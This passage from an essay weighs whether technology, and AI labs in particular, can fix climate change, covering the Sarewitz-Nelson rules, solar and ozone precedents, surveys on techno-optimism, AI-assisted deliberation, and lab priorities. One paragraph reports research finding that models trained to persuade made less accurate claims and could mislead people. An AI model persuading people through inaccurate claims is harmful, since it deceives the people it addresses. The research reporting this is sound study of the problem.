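Weinberg and his critics both had good examples, so it would help to know in advance which problems technology can fix. In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, the economist who asked why a country that reached the moon could not fix its slums, proposed a test in *Nature*. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports that they wanted to give policymakers a better idea of where to invest in technology and what to expect from it. Their essay compares vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* notes that both have a large body of research behind them, but Sarewitz and Nelson argue that research has improved vaccination far more than reading instruction.

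Their rules, in simpler words, are:

- The technology should contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution, so that it works much the same way whoever uses it.
- People should be able to judge the results by clear criteria that few of them dispute.
- Research should improve a standard technology that already exists, instead of having to create one.

A vaccine passes all three rules. It produces immunity in rich cities and poor villages, doctors can count infections, and laboratories can improve an existing vaccine. How well a reading method works depends on the teacher and the class, so even a good one fails the first rule.

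The table applies the rules to three ways of tackling climate change. The verdicts are rough judgements.

| | Does it work much the same everywhere? | Can people agree on the results? | Is there a standard technology to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from the air | Yes | Mostly | Barely |
| A carbon price | No | Partly | No |

A solar panel turns light into electricity without requiring its owner to do anything, and anyone can check its output on a meter. Researchers have been improving the silicon cell since the 1950s and have moved on to perovskites, a newer family of materials that the IEA says accounts for over 70% of solar cell patents. The panel falls slightly short of the first rule because it cuts emissions only if somebody burns less fuel as a result, which depends on the grid and on demand.

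Sarewitz and Nelson chose air capture as a climate technology that meets their criteria. A machine that removes carbon dioxide works directly on the cause of the warming, regardless of who produced the gas or what their government thinks. The result can be measured in tonnes, though engineers have to subtract the emissions from running the machine and check that the gas stays underground. Sarewitz and Nelson also thought the technology looked feasible, but eighteen years later that is the weakest part of their case. IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot* describes carbon removal as expensive and unproven at scale.

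Capturing carbon dioxide from chimneys faces similar problems. Hauber (2026), in *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization, and storage*, points to high costs and the custom design of each project. A factory that makes a million identical panels can learn from every batch, but engineers who design each capture plant from scratch have little to standardise. Hauber reports that carbon capture contributes less than 5% of the effort by 2050 in the IEA's projections. AI could help here in the way the labs hope, by finding a material good enough to become the standard core that the third rule requires.

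Few people want to buy what a carbon capture machine produces, even if the machine works well. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules don't cover who will pay, which is a serious omission for a technology whose benefits go to everyone. A carbon price could create customers, because a company would pay for capture when it cost less than the carbon charge.

A carbon price isn't a technology, and it fails the rules for much the same reasons it scored badly on Wei's measures: voters can undo it, and people disagree about what a good one would be. The rules identify where research is likely to succeed, but they don't determine what is worth doing. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, economists at the University of Zaragoza, sensibly treat them as a way to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing policies.

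### When cheap technology changes the politics

The rules treat politics as something a good technology can avoid. Many supporters of innovation go further and claim that technology changes what politicians can do. They argue that people who lose from regulation organise against it, whereas those who gain from a new industry lobby to keep it. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the international version of the argument, in which climate negotiators mostly haggle over who bears the burden, and there would be no burden to share if clean energy became cheaper than fossil fuel.

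The best precedent is the effort to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs. DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000. Substitutes made the tougher deal possible, because the companies that sold CFCs could sell the replacements.

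Politics also produced the substitutes for CFCs. DuPont largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when American regulation seemed less likely, and resumed once a treaty seemed probable. Climate change is a harder problem because fossil fuels supply about 80% of the world's energy, whereas only a few dozen companies made CFCs. Still, the ozone case is strong evidence that technology does more than distract from politics.

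Solar power has a similar history on a much larger scale. Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity from 2000, Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories to meet the demand, and panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Panels were then cheap enough that people could buy them without caring about the climate. The energy think tank Ember estimates that Pakistan, where grid electricity is expensive and unreliable, imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024. Households and businesses bought most of them, without a major climate policy. The boom also created a new political problem, because it left Pakistan's utilities with fewer customers to share their fixed costs.

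Official forecasters have underrated this effect. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* shows that fast-improving clean technologies have greatly outpaced the IEA's scenarios based on current or stated policies, although the world remains off track for net zero. Batteries followed the same pattern. The IEA traces their success first to public research, then to governments that signalled demand for electric vehicles, and then to companies that competed to meet that demand. Cheap technology changed the politics in each case, but only after politicians had helped lower its price. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist, makes the same point about fusion in *Realism About Techno-Optimism*. The first fusion experiment to release more energy than its lasers delivered took place in an American government laboratory.

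The writer John Aziz goes much further in *Net Zero Won't Fix Climate Change. Technology Will* (2026), where he argues that people should treat warming as an engineering problem instead of a moral failing. He begins with the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which released about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the world by about half a degree over the following fifteen months. He takes this as proof that people could physically reduce warming. He proposes abundant energy, carbon removal and direct control of the temperature.

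Aziz also thinks asking Europeans to consume less misses the point. The IEA expects China to add about 2,600 terawatt-hours of annual electricity demand by 2030, roughly what the whole European Union uses, and China already has 1,195 coal-fired power stations. Aziz is right that no sacrifice in Europe could offset growth on that scale, and that people in poorer countries will keep buying energy. This is a strong argument for making clean energy cheap, but a weaker one against European climate policy, since German subsidies helped create the solar panels that China now installs. Higher electricity demand also doesn't have to mean burning more coal.

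Copying the Pinatubo eruption would also be a poor way to avoid politics. Its particles fell out of the air within a few years, so people would have to keep spraying new ones for as long as the carbon dioxide remained. If a war or an election interrupted the spraying, much of the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two. The spraying would also alter rainfall, perhaps for the worse in some countries. Somebody would have to choose the world's temperature, which is a clear example of what Rittel and Webber called a wicked problem.

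### Jensen Huang's promise and Noah Gordon's reply

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a broader promise about technology to the columnist Ezra Klein. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) quotes him as certain that the world will burn "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years' time. But he also said the world had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, and advised anyone who wanted to make progress on climate change to "lean into AI". He didn't say which technology AI would deliver; it could be solar, nuclear fission, fusion or hydro.

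Huang has been making such promises for years. DeSmog's *Nvidia CEO Praises Trump Energy Chief* (2025) reports them alongside his public thanks to the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, whom the site calls a climate denier. Nvidia sells the chips this work would require, so Huang has a financial motive for advising people to lean into AI, though that doesn't make his advice wrong.

Noah Gordon, writing in Jacobin, concedes that AI might well achieve or assist with astonishing breakthroughs before the middle of the century, and that nobody can fully describe a technology before its invention. He objects that people like Huang have not thought about how technology and political economy interact, not that they are lying. A well-meaning AI company may not dare to slow down while its competitors press ahead, and technical progress may not change political relations quickly enough to avert catastrophe.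 He argues that using AI to stop climate change would require taking it under public control.

Gordon compares Huang's optimism with the early climate models of the economist William Nordhaus, which assumed that a "backstop technology" would eventually replace all fossil fuels. The comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus, who spent decades arguing for a carbon tax. Gordon also mocks later models in which carbon removal grows a thousandfold in two or three decades although nobody makes money from it. That would take growth of 26 to 41% a year. Solar power has grown that fast, from about one gigawatt of capacity in 2000 to more than 1,000 in 2022, so the growth rate alone is not absurd. The real difficulty is the lack of profit, because carbon removal, unlike solar power, has very few paying customers.

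Public control of AI labs is less convincing as a remedy than the diagnosis behind it. State-owned companies produce roughly half of the world's oil, and public ownership has not made them willing to leave it in the ground. A government that controlled an AI lab could direct it to work on carbon capture materials, which the lab might otherwise neglect, but the government would still have to win political support for building power lines.

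### Does hope of a fix weaken action now?

Promises like Huang's could do harm even if they eventually came true, because they could persuade people to wait. Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won’t save the planet* describes research by Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, who traced a long cycle of technological promises and revised climate targets. Each promised technology, such as fusion or machines that remove carbon dioxide, made it easier to put off cutting emissions. Low (2026) adds in *The changing shape of climate technofixes* that many of the people and companies now promoting speculative technologies are also making the crisis worse.

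*“Tech Optimism” Vs. Realistic Hope* (Ball, 2026) describes an early case in which President George H. W. Bush relied on research and markets to argue against binding limits in the 1992 climate treaty, which he signed once it contained none. Such a history can't establish that the promise of new technology caused the delay. Bush also said the American way of life was not up for negotiation, and a president who believes that will find some argument against limits, whatever engineers promise.

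Surveys can at least test whether the attitudes go together. In *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*, Dablander and colleagues (2026) asked 9,199 scientists in 115 countries whether "advances in technology will largely solve the problems caused by climate change". A little more than a quarter agreed and 44% disagreed, according to Daily Baltic's *Tech-optimistic scientists are less likely to act on climate* (2026). The optimists were 23% less likely to sign petitions or join demonstrations, and 18% less likely to make big changes in their lives, such as flying less. These are relative differences, so if 30% of the sceptics had signed a petition, about 23% of the optimists would have.

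Optimism was most common in the natural and applied sciences and among scientists on the political right. Dablander (2025) noted that climate researchers were as prone to it as anyone else, so knowing the subject well doesn't seem to reduce it.

The survey shows a correlation, which could have several explanations. Faith in technology may make scientists less active, or scientists who don't want to stop flying may find that faith comforting. Conservative politics could also encourage the belief and discourage the protests. Yet Ball quotes the paper as saying that a one-unit increase in optimism "decreases engagement by 3.2 percentage points", which implies cause and effect.

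Most of the optimists also seem to have thought that fundamental social, political and economic changes were necessary. UC San Diego's *Climate crisis survey reveals scientists willingness to act and barriers to action* describes an earlier report on what seems to be the same survey, in which 91% of respondents said so. If at least 25% expected technology to solve most of the problem, then at least 16% must have held both views, which is well over half of the optimists.

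A Dutch study, *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change*, tried to estimate a causal effect. It asked 23,395 people whether they would give 1% of their household's monthly income to address climate change. After adjusting for other differences between people, the study estimates that believing technology alone is enough makes someone 18.7% less likely to be willing to give. The effect was much smaller on the political right, where few people were willing anyway. The estimate depends on the assumption that the researchers adjusted for everything that matters, and respondents who said yes didn't have to give any money.

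Experiments avoid the first of these weaknesses because researchers randomly choose who hears about the hoped-for fix. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults information about different ways of removing carbon dioxide. People who read about machines that capture carbon dioxide felt less threatened by climate change, which slightly lowered their support for cutting emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests didn't have this effect, and it raised support among conservatives.

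A German experiment found the reverse with a more drastic technology. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, told some of their more than 600 participants about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, as Pinatubo did. Those participants then spent more of their own money on offsetting emissions than the others did, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. Hope of a fix can evidently weaken action, but the effect in these experiments is small and depends on the fix. A pleasant, vague fix like Huang's probably reassures people more than a frightening one. Neither experiment tested politicians, who have more reason than the public to want an excuse for not acting.

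Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist whom The Guardian asked to comment on the scientists' survey, thinks the damage is already serious. In *Technological Optimism and the Unspoken Abandonment of Paris* (2026), he calls for a "Marshall Plan on speed" to build low-carbon technology, but argues that this is now far from enough. Staying below 2°C would require emissions to fall every year by much more than they did at the height of the Covid pandemic. He thinks no building programme can cut emissions that fast unless people also use less energy. The wealthy would have to make most of the cuts, since richer households in Britain use four to five times as much energy as poorer ones.

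Anderson concedes to objectors that few countries have chosen to consume less, and that climate policy could lose voters' support by asking them to do so. In a post recommending the article, Ackers (2026) answers that governments have often limited consumption, citing rationing in the Second World War, driving restrictions after 1973 and austerity budgets after 2008. These examples support the objection more than Ackers intends. People accepted rationing because of a war they expected to end, and austerity was unpopular.

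In the IEA's path to net zero, energy-related emissions fall from 38 billion tonnes in 2024 to about 18 billion in 2035. That is 6.6% a year, compared with a fall of around 5% in 2020, so Anderson is right about the speed. But most of the cuts come from technology, including nearly four times as much renewable capacity, and household energy costs stay close to today's. Warming still passes 1.5°C in this scenario and peaks at about 1.65°C. Anderson and the IEA agree that the equipment is necessary but disagree about how fast countries can install it. Anderson's pessimism looks justified by the record of American grid connections, although cutting wealthy people's consumption that fast would be at least as hard.

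### Can AI help with the politics itself?

If the hardest obstacles are disagreements, AI might be able to work on those directly. Google DeepMind has tried this with the Habermas Machine, a system named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

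Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the draft with the best combined ranking. The members then criticise it, and the language model revises it to take account of their criticisms.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and found them clearer and less biased. The groups' views also moved closer together after the discussion. The successful statements included dissenting views while still following the majority. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

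The 56% to 44% preference is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Above all, nobody in these groups had to give anything up. A town that objects to a power line might use such a system to discover that residents would accept it if the cables near the school were buried and their bills were lower. A company or government would still have to be willing to pay for both.

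Other researchers have used AI to change people's minds one at a time. In *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3’s communication with diverse social groups on contentious topics* (2024), Chen, Shao and colleagues had more than 3,000 people chat with an early OpenAI model about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who were least supportive beforehand disliked the conversations most, but their views moved about 6% towards the supportive end of the scale. Part of that shift may be a statistical illusion, because people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time.

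Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran a better-controlled test in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model argued against it with evidence specific to what each person had written. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Because the study covered many kinds of conspiracy theories, it is stronger evidence that facts can persuade doubters in general than it is for any particular claim about climate sceptics.

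Most people underestimate how widely others support climate action and overestimate how much action others take. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that fixing these mistaken beliefs may not lead to more action. Even real concern must be organised before it affects the law. Behavioral Scientist's *Climate Change Is Getting Worse. Why Don’t We See More Action?* cites decades of sociology and political science showing that grievances and need do not automatically produce movements or reforms.

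Anyone with a product or position to promote can use AI to persuade people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An oil company could use such a model against a carbon tax as easily as a government could use it in favour of one. But a government would have more to lose if it were caught using false claims, because residents who learned that a chatbot had misled them into accepting a power line would be much harder to persuade about the next one.

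## Should AI labs put urgent problems first?

AI labs could do far more work on urgent problems without giving up much, and they have good reason to. The case for putting such problems ahead of everything else is weaker. It rests on four premises:

1. The labs control something that is scarce elsewhere.
2. It would do more good on urgent problems than on demonstration problems such as Navier-Stokes.
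3. The labs can tell which urgent problems to work on.
4. The labs have a duty to do so.

### What the labs have that others lack

Critics usually want the labs to redirect their compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in court in May that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). That is about $5.7 million an hour. Willison estimates that OpenAI's whole effort on the Millennium problems cost $15 million, which the company spends on computing in about two hours and forty minutes. The share for Navier-Stokes, $6.5 million, equals little more than an hour's spending. Even if the internal model cost ten times the public price, the whole effort would equal about a day's spending.

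OpenAI also pays for applied work, mostly through the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the company. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reports a grant to a cancer centre in North Carolina a week after the Navier-Stokes announcement. The grant will fund data for personalised cancer vaccines. It is one of several health-data grants, together worth more than $125 million, that Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced for the foundation in *Public Data for Health*. The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, expects it to invest at least $1 billion in a year (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The table's figure for OpenAI's research budget is from the Financial Times, as reported in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

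| Spending | Amount | Compared with the $15 million effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer vaccine data | $40 million | 2.7 times |
| All the first health data grants | over $125 million | over 8 times |
| The foundation's plans for one year | at least $1 billion | at least 67 times |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | about $19 billion | about 1,270 times |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 | $50 billion | about 3,300 times |

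So if OpenAI gave up famous theorems, it would free very little for medicine or the climate. The foundation's $1 billion, at the bottom of the table, is a better target for criticism. It equals only 2% of the computing budget and has to cover disease, jobs, community programmes and protection against harm from AI. Taylor doesn't list climate change as a priority, although the foundation does help pay for monsoon forecasts.

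Anthropic's public offers are smaller. In July, Anthropic (2026) invited researchers on rare diseases to apply for free use of its models. Each award is worth up to $50,000 over six months, according to Technion's *Anthropic* (2026), a notice from the Israeli university. The company's costs for the first half of the year, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), come to about $570 a second, so the largest award equals about a minute and a half of that spending.

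Compute may not be the scarce resource. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A government or battery company that wanted chips could rent them elsewhere.

Many urgent problems are short of data instead. Mahajan and Trefethen note that in parts of mathematics, people can verify an AI breakthrough without collecting new data. They expect many remaining advances against disease to need more observations. To design a personalised cancer vaccine, for example, researchers sequence a tumour and predict which of its proteins will appear on the surface of its cells. Measuring directly which proteins appear there is difficult and expensive, and so is measuring how strongly the patient's immune system reacts to each one. The North Carolina team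 will take both measurements for hundreds of tumours. Another grant will pay a group to seek out and publish the files of failed drug programmes, which companies usually keep private.

AlphaFold shows how much such data can cost. Hassabis says biologists spent thirty to forty years working out the 150,000 protein structures it learned from, and that this was "just about enough". The Protein Data Bank, which stores the structures, has estimated that replacing one would cost about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing all 150,000 would cost $15 billion, a thousand times the estimate for OpenAI's effort on the Millennium problems.

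Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point more generally in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He proposed considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when other things, such as data, the speed of experiments and human institutions, are limited. For capturing carbon dioxide, the returns to more compute may already be low. Meta and Georgia Tech have simulated more than 8,400 materials, and someone now has to make the good ones. If making and testing a material costs $5,000, the $15 million would pay for 3,000 materials.

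But the labs have plenty of money, which can buy tests as well as chips. They also have unreleased models, which outsiders can't rent. One of these solved Navier-Stokes, and OpenAI described it as "significantly more capable" than the best model it sold. Early access to such a model, with engineers who know how to use it, is scarcer than computing time. The premise holds if the resource is money, unreleased models and skilled staff, but not if it is compute alone.

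### Should general ability come first?

Demonstration problems have some benefits that should count when they are compared with flood forecasts. Aaronson expects the theorems to be useful eventually, and the results also inform the public. OpenAI presented the September run as an evaluation of a model whose training had begun only four days earlier, and said the world needed to know how fast AI was progressing. A proof that a computer can check is an unusually clear warning of that progress. A new battery material would also impress people, but they might argue for years about how much of the work the AI did.

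The more ambitious reply is that labs should build general ability first because it will solve the rest. Altman (2024) suggested in his September essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be only "a few thousand days" away. He listed "fixing the climate" and a space colony among the triumphs that would "eventually become commonplace". Capital Brief, an Australian news site, described the essay as closer to a manifesto or a victory lap.

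A month later Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was asked about AI's energy use. He expected the world to miss its climate goals anyway "because we are not organized to do it", and concluded, "I’d rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, objected that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. A bigger problem for Schmidt's argument is that if countries miss their goals because they are badly organised, they may not need a better invention.

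In his essay, Amodei predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He also expected AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat.

All three have since accepted some limits on AI, though not for the sake of the climate. In March 2025 Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which advised the United States against a crash programme to build superintelligence because rivals might sabotage it. A month later he told Congress that AI quickly needed energy of every kind, renewable or not. Altman's company wrote in September 2026 that its goals "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". In November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

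Elsayed-Ali (2025) calls the predictions by Altman and Schmidt "wildly optimistic". The investor Andrew Beebe is more sympathetic in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). He concedes that Google's emissions were more than 50% higher in 2024 than five years earlier, but offers the American Airlines contrail trial as a reason for hope. That trial used a narrow model, however, so it doesn't support waiting for a general model.

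Waiting does harm because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's 2021 report on climate physics estimates about 0.45°C of warming for every thousand billion tonnes. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, including from deforestation, so each year at this rate adds 0.018°C. If Altman's "few thousand days" means 3,000, the world would emit about 330 billion tonnes in that time and warm by another 0.15°C. Most of that warming would happen whatever the labs did, so the harm from waiting is only the part that applied work could have prevented.

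Suppose applied work started now would produce something that cuts emissions by 4 billion tonnes a year from 2030, while a lab that built general ability first would find something that cuts twice as much, but later. Both figures are generous, since the IEA estimates that full use of today's AI applications would save 1.4 billion tonnes a year.

| Plan | Avoided by 2050 (billion tonnes) | Avoided by 2060 (billion tonnes) |
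|---|---|---|
| Applied work first: 4 a year from 2030 | 80 | 120 |
| General ability first: 8 a year from 2040 | 80 | 160 |
| General ability first, five years late: 8 a year from 2045 | 40 | 120 |

Developing general AI ability first is a reasonable plan if it works on time. In that case, it catches up with working on urgent problems first in 2050 and does better afterward. A five-year delay moves that date to 2060, and by then some damage, such as the loss of a coral reef, would be permanent. The plan also depends on the general system's skill transferring to climate problems and on countries building what it invents.

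Labs can do both, however. Suppose OpenAI spent 1% of its computing budget, $500 million a year, on cutting emissions directly, and that its compute would otherwise double every year. With 1% less, it would reach any given level of compute about five days late. If the general system were certain to save 8 billion tonnes a year, the delay would mean a one-time loss of 116 million tonnes in savings. More than half of the cuts that the IPCC identified cost less than $20 a tonne. At $20 a tonne, $500 million would save 25 million tonnes every year and make up the loss during the fifth year.

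Even a firm believer in general AI should therefore accept some applied work now, as long as compute keeps growing fast. If compute grew by only 10% a year, having 1% less of it would delay general AI by more than five weeks, and the applied work would need over thirty years to make up for that delay.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to putting general ability first. They use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions that somebody will have to make anyway. A lab that promises to fix the climate later can avoid deciding which part of the problem to fix, how to measure success and who should benefit. These decisions take more work the longer people leave them. They would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific ones.

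### Who should choose the problems?

Hassabis thinks the most important near-term uses of AI are in human health, especially diseases that mostly affect poorer parts of the world, and then in energy, climate and the environment. The ranking is sensible, but it is one executive's view, and Hassabis himself says that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science".

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists should choose their own problems. He imagined a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. The group would gain little from its size if each helper worked alone with a separate set of pieces, and if one person directed everybody, the work could go no faster than that person could think. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond whenever another fits a piece. Polanyi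 thought scientists coordinate in the same way by reading one another's results, and that no central authority could match them.

He also thought nobody could predict which discoveries would be useful. In January 1945 a BBC radio programme asked him and Bertrand Russell for practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded within months. He wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

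The history of AI gives Polanyi some support. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want better goals for the field, recall that researchers sidelined neural networks for decades for reasons that turned out to be wrong, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. But most of those misjudgements came from other scientists, the people whose judgement Polanyi trusted. He also underestimated how much anyone can steer research. Public money for cancer research shaped what biologists studied, even though it did not cure every cancer.

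In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher gave a democratic answer, an ideal he called well-ordered science. Science is well ordered if its agenda matches the one that representatives of different groups in society would agree on after an informed discussion. The representatives would first learn from experts what research might achieve. They would also learn what the other groups need, and revise their own wishes in response. Experts would then estimate each line of research's chances of success, and the representatives would agree on how to divide the budget. Kitcher rejected simple majority voting on research because he thought people who know little about a field would neglect work whose value they couldn't see.

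Kitcher's ideal is hard to apply because it doesn't require anyone to hold the discussion. A lab could claim that informed citizens would want it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody could show otherwise. Some of them probably would want to pay for a little pure mathematics. But people who understood drought seem much less likely to approve of how money is now divided between larger models and everything else.

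Real governments are an imperfect substitute for Kitcher's representatives. Anthropic is a partner in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to use AI in science that could affect the work of all 17 national laboratories. One of the partnership's three areas is "American energy dominance". A company can defend following an elected government's priorities as democratic, but energy dominance could as easily mean more gas as more solar power.

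Neither philosopher's argument gives much support to a private company that picks its problems alone. Polanyi defended a community of independent scientists who publish their work and judge one another. His objections to a government planner would presumably also apply to a chief executive who directs 10,000 agents. Within the Navier-Stokes run, OpenAI did use something like his jigsaw method. Different groups of agents tried different approaches, and the researchers passed the most useful ideas between them. But OpenAI chose the problem, and the labs don't publish their failures, so mathematicians elsewhere could not adjust their work in response.

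In Kitcher's view, a company's legal right to choose doesn't make its choice a good one. The practical lesson from both is that a lab should get advice from outside scientists who know which problems are ready to solve, and from people outside the lab who would live with the results. In Majumdar's interviews, researchers admitted adding technical improvements that their partners did not need, which suggests why the second group matters.

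### Do companies have a duty to help?

An AI company might agree with everything so far but still argue that solving climate change is somebody else's job. Governments have more power over emissions, oil companies have caused more of them, and a shareholder who wanted to support climate research could have donated to it.

US law requires slightly more of Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. That could include a lot of climate work but doesn't require any. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not others the company affects, can sue over how directors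 strike this balance. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The moral case is better than the legal one. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable importance ought to do so. Many readers find this principle too demanding, because it could oblige them to give away most of what they own. But the demand on AI labs can be modest. A lab that gave up 1% of its annual compute would lose a few days' worth, which Singer would be unlikely to consider a sacrifice.

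Two other reasons apply to AI labs in particular. Their data centres add to emissions, so they owe something for the damage, as any polluter does. Their leaders have also used the prospect of a solution to climate change to justify building more data centres. If a lab asks the public to accept new gas plants because AI will fix the climate, the public has reason to expect the lab to do some work on the problem.

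Competition is the hardest excuse to dismiss. Anthropic's core plan is to build AI that improves AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A lab in that position can't put climate change first, because it might soon have no models worth redirecting. But a rival would gain very little from a five-day lead. Labs therefore have a duty to do a substantial amount of applied work, though this falls well short of putting urgent problems first.

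### Narrow tools or general systems?

Some people who worry about advanced AI want the applied work without the general systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement accepts that AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, had proposed in *Keep the Future Human* that March to bar systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three instead.

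Narrow models have produced nearly all of AI's successes on climate so far, which supports Aguirre's position quite well. His position is harder to apply to systems like AlphaEvolve, which works on one narrow task at a time but relies on a general language model. Narrow tools can also be dangerous, since a model that designs useful proteins might help design a toxin.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have broad knowledge but no goals of its own. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities, and people would decide what to do with the answers. It could suggest why a carbon-capture material fails in damp air, but it could not order chemicals. Nobody has yet shown that it would be as useful as an agent, and a competitor could probably turn it into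 an agent by connecting it to other software.

Other critics distrust the applied goals themselves. *Artificial Power* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues that companies use the promise of AGI to brush aside objections to what they are building now. Governments can use applied goals in a similar way. Anthropic's announcement about the Genesis Mission gives growing international competition in AI as one reason for the work on energy and biology.

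A good cause can become a reason to race when people calculate the harm done by delay. Anyone convinced that general AI would save 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would think Amodei's six-week delay meant 920 million tonnes of extra emissions, more than twice what the IEA expects all data centres to emit in 2035. If the cause were cancer, the same person could measure the delay in deaths, and any time spent on safety tests would seem to kill people.

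A lab can reduce this danger by choosing applied projects that would still make sense if it never trained a larger model. Contrail forecasts, grid calculations and tests of capture materials would qualify, but "fixing the climate" with superintelligence would not. The 920 million tonnes would warm the world by about 0.0004°C, which would be worth accepting if six weeks of extra work made a disaster even slightly less likely.

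## What would move effort toward urgent problems?

AI labs are more likely to work on an urgent problem if outsiders have already prepared it with public data and a trusted test, or if somebody has promised to pay for the solution. Preparing a problem has the best record of attracting a lab. Promising to pay also reaches companies that build things, which matters more when the invention already exists.

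### How biologists prepared the protein problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. They share their results through the public Protein Data Bank, which grew out of a collection at a US government laboratory, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

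By the early 1990s, several groups of scientists believed they could predict a protein's shape from its sequence. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of their successes may have involved proteins whose shapes they already knew. In 1994, a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), that ruled this out.

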